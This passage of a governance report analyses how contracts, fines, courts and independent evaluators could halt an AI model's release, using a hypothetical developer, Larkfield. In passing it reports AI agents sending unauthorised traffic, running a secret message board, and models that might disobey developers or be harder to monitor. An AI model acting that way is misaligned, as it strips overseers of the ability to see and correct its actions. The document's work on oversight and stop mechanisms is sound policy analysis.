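Most other state lawsuits against OpenAI concern harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida sued the company and Sam Altman personally in June 2026, seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land (2026)). The Florida Attorney General alleges that both ignored expert warnings and falsely assured users that the product was safe. A win for Florida could help establish when an assurance about safety counts as deception, even though the harm is quite different.

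### Musk v. OpenAI

The trial of Elon Musk's case against OpenAI produced sworn testimony about skipped safety reviews. It ended on 18 May 2026 without a decision on whether those reviews had been skipped. The jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it immediately (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

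Musk had three years to bring his claim that OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust, and two years to bring his claim that they had unjustly enriched themselves. He said he had understood what was happening only in 2023, but OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had known about the plan for a for-profit company since at least 2017. The jury did not decide whether Altman and Greg Brockman had breached their duty to the nonprofit's mission, as Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports.

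Even if Musk had sued in time, the case might not have settled the safety questions. His claims were about what had become of a charity and its money. The reviews came up as evidence of how OpenAI's leaders behaved, and the jury could have ruled for him without deciding whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review. Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and undo the company's restructuring. He did not ask it to enforce the joint safety board's procedures, and he would have had trouble enforcing them as an outsider to that arrangement.

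Musk said he would appeal and that the court had ruled only on "a calendar technicality" (CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact.

Time limits on legal claims are a particular problem for safety promises because breaches can stay hidden. Microsoft admitted the India test about nineteen months after it took place, so a two-year limit running from the date of the breach would have left a claimant about five months to sue. Some limits start only when the claimant could reasonably have discovered the breach, but a jury may disagree with the claimant about that date, as it did in Musk's case.

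### Whether a fine can deter an early release

Suppose Larkfield would gain $200 million by releasing Tern a month early, without a review it promised. A fine deters the release if its size multiplied by the chance that Larkfield has to pay it is more than $200 million.

Even if Larkfield were certain to pay a $1 million fine, it would still be $199 million better off. A $3 million fine for a repeat violation would make almost no difference. For the penalty to equal the $200 million gain, a court would have to find 200 separate violations at $1 million each.

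By contrast, a fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $600 million if Larkfield's revenue is $20 billion. On average, the fine would exceed the $200 million gain if the chance of paying it is above one third.

A one-in-three chance of paying the fine is hard to reach because several things have to happen. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the regulator discovers the breach, a 60% chance that it then brings a case and wins, and a 70% chance that the fine survives an appeal. The combined chance is 33.6%, just over one third. If the regulator imposes half the maximum, as it might for a first offence, the chance of paying has to exceed two thirds. Delay also weakens the fine. If Larkfield discounts future payments at 10% a year and pays the full $600 million after three years, the fine costs it about $450 million in today's terms, and the necessary chance rises from one third to 44%.

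The sum leaves out the consequences that may matter most. An order to withdraw Tern for a month could cost Larkfield about as much as it gained by releasing early, regardless of the cap on fines. Anthropic lost its general-use model for eighteen days under an export order that involved no fine. The injunction California wants may therefore worry OpenAI more than the penalties.

Liability for harm could also outweigh the gain. If skipping the review raises the chance of a $10 billion accident by three percentage points, expected damage rises by $300 million. Larkfield would take that into account only if it expected to pay. Victims would have to prove that its carelessness caused their losses, which is difficult when a criminal used the model or when several companies' models could have done the same thing. A company also cannot pay more than it has, so the threat of liability is least effective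 against the largest disasters.

Damage to a developer's reputation is the hardest consequence to price. Banks and hospitals may avoid a supplier that broke a safety promise, and good researchers may leave it. But customers in a hurry for the best model may not care much, and a month's lead over competitors just before a share sale could be worth far more than $200 million.

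## How to write an agreement that can stop a deployment

A developer may find a fine worth paying if an early release earns enough. A safety agreement should therefore aim to stop the deployment, not rely on a court to punish the developer later. Before choosing any wording, the parties have to settle who makes the final decision when they disagree.

### Who should have final authority

Developers can make a good case for keeping the power to stop a deployment themselves. Their staff built the model, can read its training records and can switch it off within minutes, and the company answers to customers and courts if something goes wrong. Some people in the industry regard safety as an engineering matter for companies to handle. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites Jensen Huang of Nvidia for the view that companies should get the engineering right internally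 instead of slowing down, while independent evaluators ask questions as financial auditors do. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives outsiders a similar role. They examine evidence that the company cannot publish, then share their conclusions, and Anthropic remains "publicly accountable" for what it decides.

The best objection is that a company can have the information without understanding it. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that OpenAI saw its agents' unauthorised traffic two months before it understood what the traffic meant, despite having full access to its own systems. A developer can reply that an outsider would have learned of the traffic from the same engineers, and probably later. That is a strong argument for letting a developer stop its own models without asking anyone, but a much weaker one for letting it overrule someone else's objection.

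The case for an independent body is mainly about money. A developer earns revenue by saying yes and loses it by saying no, so it will tend to resolve doubts in favour of release. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) applied this reasoning to the four evaluators that OpenAI engaged in November. It argued that in a truly independent investigation OpenAI would not have the final say on much of what the evaluators examine. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

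An independent body is biased towards delay, because it loses nothing when a useful model comes out late. Voters also cannot remove its members. It may also lack the capacity to judge. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

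Supporters of a right to stop a deployment can answer that an agreement can limit the damage from a bad objection by keeping the stop short and allowing an appeal. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), a proposal for institutional vetoes over how others use research, would confine a veto to predefined categories of risk and to credible, documented dangers. These limits make the right easier for a developer to accept, but if they are too narrow, they exclude dangers that nobody foresaw. For example, few people drafting a list of risks in 2025 would have thought to include a secret message board run by agents.

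Those who favour the state point out that a contract binds only the companies that sign it, while a law binds their competitors too. Legislators also have a public mandate to decide how much risk everyone else should bear. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a contract but concede that it will not be enough, because a developer that would lose years of work if it stopped could withdraw or move the work abroad. Little law of this kind exists so far. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping a system in only seven. None of them fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system could run again.

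The most serious objection to state authority is that officials may use it arbitrarily. After the government's interventions of June 2026, Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* complained that "vibes" instead of clear rules were guiding critical business decisions. Companies can also influence officials. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, wrote that a few last-minute calls in May had derailed an executive order that claimed no mandatory authority. The details of the federal review remain secret, and Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that the White House has not disclosed who the reviewers are.

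Supporters of state authority can reply that these faults come from letting officials decide at their own discretion. A statute with a published test, fixed deadlines and a right of appeal would correct most of them. This is the most convincing position for the long term, but Congress has not passed such a statute, and developers will release models in the meantime.

An agreement signed now can divide decisions between parties. The developer can keep the power to stop its own models at any time. An independent body can have the power to hold a deployment for a limited period, and a court or a state can enforce that hold. The developer gives up only the power to go ahead over an objection. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this with a rocket launch, where the controllers ask each station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket.

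### Three questions for a developer

Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to answer three questions in public:

- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do when they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

A company's answer counts only if it includes a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a way to stop deployment that the company has used or has tested in front of independent observers. If the company has done neither, it can meet the last requirement by saying so.

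The demand for a tested stop is the most useful part of the paper, because a drill can reveal problems that are not visible in the contract. Suppose Larkfield's evaluator orders a practice stop at 10:00. Customers lose access to Tern at 10:40, but a partner's copy runs until evening, and two internal agents keep working overnight because nobody had listed them. Perez gives a reason to expect such results. Several organisations may share control of a system of AI agents, so stopping it at one point can leave other parts active.

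OpenAI could partly meet the test. Its Preparedness Framework specifies who decides, and Zico Kolter's testimony about two requested delays provides a number. But the testimony doesn't include dates, and the delays were requested, not necessarily imposed.

The paper proposes three measures to go with the questions. First, developers would record each consequential decision before anyone acts on it, including the evidence, the challenge to the decision, the name of the person who made it, and whether the company could still reverse course. The challenge would come from someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on going ahead. Second, an independent supervisor, paid from a pooled fund, would be able to halt training runs above a set size, releases above a set capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a sealed environment. Third, developers would publish how long each generation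 of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it.

The two figures are meant to reveal "review debt", not to suggest that checking must be faster than building. This debt builds up when a developer starts on a new model before anyone has dealt with important findings about the last one. Each developer would also publish in advance what it must complete before taking the next step.

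A developer could publish its records and figures on its own, at modest cost, and the proposal calls for nothing more at this stage. Publication would not stop a deployment, as the proposal notes. Only the supervisor's contract would do that, and it is the least finished part of the proposal. The rules it needs are listed, such as how much evidence justifies a stop and how long a stop lasts, but the parties must set the values. The proposal would also suspend the supervisor's power over training and release until a set number of developers had signed. This protects the first company to sign, but it makes the contract look more like the joint delay that antitrust law discourages. Separate contracts, each tied to one developer's own test results, would probably carry less legal risk.

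The evidence behind the proposals is thin. The paper presents fifty older mechanisms, from quarantine to the outside auditor, as illustrations, not as proof that the same arrangements would work for AI. Three of its authors also work on tools for reviewing decisions, which they disclose. The paper is open about failures, including that of Credit Suisse, whose Swiss supervisor had worried about the bank for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. The paper concludes that someone should also record and review a supervisor's decisions not to act, and any stop right should include that rule.

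### How a mine inspector stops work

US mine inspectors can stop work in a dangerous area, a power that AI evaluators lack. Under section 107(a) of the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, a federal inspector who finds an imminent danger must order the mine's operator to withdraw everyone from the affected area except those needed to fix the problem. The Act defines an imminent danger as a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before it can be corrected.

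The order lasts until an inspector determines that the danger and its causes no longer exist. The operator can ask an independent commission to overturn the order, but must withdraw the miners first. The Act also requires at least four inspections of every underground mine each year and forbids advance notice of them.

A safety agreement could borrow the definition, which compares how soon harm could occur with how soon someone could prevent it. An evaluator would then have to prove only that Tern could do serious damage before Larkfield finished the repair, not that it will cause a disaster. The agreement could also copy the rule on restarts, under which OpenAI would have needed an outsider to agree that the cause was gone before it resumed its cybersecurity tests in July 2026.

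The comparison with mine inspectors has limits. An inspector can measure methane with an instrument, but nobody has a comparably reliable test for whether a model will disobey its developer. An inspector's authority also comes from Congress, while an evaluator's would come from a contract and end with it. These differences justify a shorter stop and a quicker appeal than the mining law provides, but they don't justify letting the developer continue the deployment during the dispute.

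### The terms and what they cost

The table lists the terms an agreement needs if it is to stop a deployment, with suggested wording for each term and its drawbacks for the developer.

| Term | What to aim for | What it costs the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models and stages | Every version above a stated capability, from first internal use to new features | Slower internal research |
| Trigger | A dated event or a test result, whichever comes first | The freedom to argue that no review is due |
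| Evidence access | Logs, saved versions and private interviews, with written reasons for any refusal | Staff time and some risk to trade secrets |
| Named decision-maker | One person on each side, with a deputy | Personal exposure for that person |
| Time limit | A fixed number of days for each step | Pressure on its own staff |
| Written answer | Reasons for rejecting an objection, before deployment | A record that a court may later demand |
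| Stop right | A hold on listed grounds, which only a panel can extend | Lost revenue and ground lost to competitors |
| Technical enforcement | Two approvals before a new version can run | Engineering work and a new point of failure |
| Publication | Immediate notice of an objection, with details after a short review | Embarrassment and hesitant customers |
| Remedy | Consent to a court order, with a state as a party | The option of paying a fine and going ahead |
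| Amendment | Both parties' consent, and no changes during a review | Flexibility as the technology changes |
| Emergencies | A short stop by either side, and a fast route for repairs | Some false alarms |

Some of the hardest bargaining has been over access to evidence. Reuters reported in October 2026 that the measures under discussion included having company employees watch embedded evaluators work, and barring evaluators from working at two developers at the same time (The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Employees would speak less frankly in front of a colleague sent to observe, so a drafter should insist on private interviews. The ban on working at two developers is better justified, but it would restrict scarce experts to one company at a time.

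Limits on what an evaluator may see need as much attention as limits on what it may publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* suggests that METR is not allowed to see Anthropic's model architecture at all. That exclusion could matter a great deal, because the researchers OpenAI dismissed had been warning about new designs that might be harder to monitor. An agreement could let one named evaluator inspect the design on site without taking a copy.

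The parties should name the individuals who can object to a release, because people often fail to use a power that everyone has. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where a man got caught in an escalator. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. If any of forty evaluators can object to a release, each may assume that a colleague will do it.

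A drafter can sometimes build on an existing power to stop a release instead of creating a new one. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce, a nonprofit, can take disagreements about access or redactions directly to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and will give the committee its complete, unredacted findings. The committee can halt a release, but the announced terms do not oblige it to reply, or OpenAI to wait while it reviews the material. The parties could fix this with one sentence: "OpenAI will not release a covered model while an assessor's objection to the committee remains unanswered." This would be a smaller concession for OpenAI than a new veto, because the company has already accepted the committee's authority.

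A stop right also needs technical enforcement, as the Bing test in India showed. Larkfield could set up its servers to reject any new version of Tern that lacks digital signatures from both Larkfield and the evaluator. Larkfield's engineers control the servers and could remove this check, but they would have to do so deliberately and would leave a record. The check would be harder to remove if a cloud provider held one of the signing keys, unless the provider also profited from selling the model. No such check works after a developer has published a model's weights, so any stop has to come before that.

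Perez offers some evidence on when technical enforcement matters most. He had two language models from different companies classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, of which he kept 1,213. Nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of these. Where a stop had been possible, what was missing was mostly legal or institutional for economic and informational harms, but mostly technical for physical harms and incidents involving AI agents. The figures are rough because they depend on two AI systems' judgement of what people could have done. They are still a reason for an agreement covering agents to treat tested shutdown procedures as thoroughly as legal rights.

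An agreement should have separate publication terms for an evaluator's objection to a release and for the details behind it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. A delay is reasonable for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but an evaluator can announce its objection without describing the flaw.

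An agreement is safer to rely on if the developer accepts in advance that a breach justifies a court order stopping the deployment than if it promises to pay a large penalty. American courts often refuse to enforce a penalty that bears little relation to the other party's loss, and an evaluator loses very little from a breach. A judge would still decide whether to grant the order, but the developer's advance agreement would make a quick order more likely. Adding a state as a party would provide an enforcer with a stronger interest and a larger budget than the evaluator has.

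The rules on emergencies and amendment need the most care, because a developer under pressure will look there for a way to avoid the agreement. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only the independent body can extend. Larkfield may also need to deploy urgently, for example to replace a version of Tern that criminals are exploiting. The agreement could allow this without prior review if the new version only adds safeguards and the evaluator can examine it within 72 hours. Withdrawal should take effect only after any review already under way has finished, so that Larkfield can't leave the agreement and release the disputed model the next day.

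### How the timetable decides the outcome

The dates in an agreement can make all its other terms ineffective. Suppose Larkfield has a new model, Heron, on a tighter schedule than Tern's. Staff start using Heron on day −60. An evaluator gets access on day 0 and has 20 days to test it. Larkfield then has 30 days to review the report before publication. But Larkfield releases Heron to customers on day 14, before the testing period ends.

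The evaluator finishes testing on day 20, six days after customers get Heron. Larkfield has kept every promise, even though the report appears on day 50, which is 36 days after the release and 110 days after internal use began.

Abolishing the 30-day review would not be enough, because the report would still appear on day 20, after the release. Earlier access would help far more. If the evaluator got access on day −60 and nothing else changed, the report would appear on day −10, 24 days before the release. However, the evaluator would finish testing 54 days before the release, and Larkfield could change Heron considerably in that time. Internal use would also still start before any testing.

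In a better draft, the evaluator tests twice. It gets access on day −60, when Heron is ready for staff to use, and spends ten days checking the monitoring and the restrictions on what Heron can reach. Internal use starts on day −50. On day −20 Larkfield freezes the version it intends to sell, and the evaluator has until day 0 to test that version and raise any objection. Larkfield has five days to answer an objection and seven days to review the report, and the two periods run at the same time.

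| Step | Original terms | Redrafted terms |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator gets access | Day 0 | Day −60 |
| Internal use begins | Day −60 | Day −50 |
| Larkfield freezes the version for customers | No duty | Day −20 |
| Testing ends | Day 20 | Day 0 |
| Larkfield answers any objection | No duty | Day 5 |
| Report appears | Day 50 | Day 7 |
| Release to customers | Day 14 | Day 14 |

The release date is unchanged, and the report now appears a week before it, 57 days after internal use began. Larkfield gives up ten days of internal use, and it cannot change Heron in the 34 days before release unless the evaluator tests the change.

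If the evaluator objects on day 0, the release has to wait for an independent panel of three, which reads Larkfield's answer and rules by day 14. If the panel rejects the objection, Heron goes out on time. If the panel upholds it, and Larkfield needs 21 days to fix the problem and the evaluator needs seven days to retest, Heron goes out on day 42, four weeks late. If evaluators object to one model in four and the panel upholds half of those objections, the average delay is 3.5 days per model.

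The parties also have to decide what happens if someone misses a deadline. The hold could expire on day 30 unless the panel extends it. Otherwise, a slow panel could block the release indefinitely, which is more power than the parties meant to give it. To keep Larkfield from withholding evidence until the hold expires, every later date, including the release, should be postponed by as many days as Larkfield is late. If it hands over Heron's logs four days late, the release moves to day 18. Under the original terms, the same delay would have cut four days from the evaluator's testing time or pushed its report back to day 54, and Larkfield would still have released Heron on day 14.
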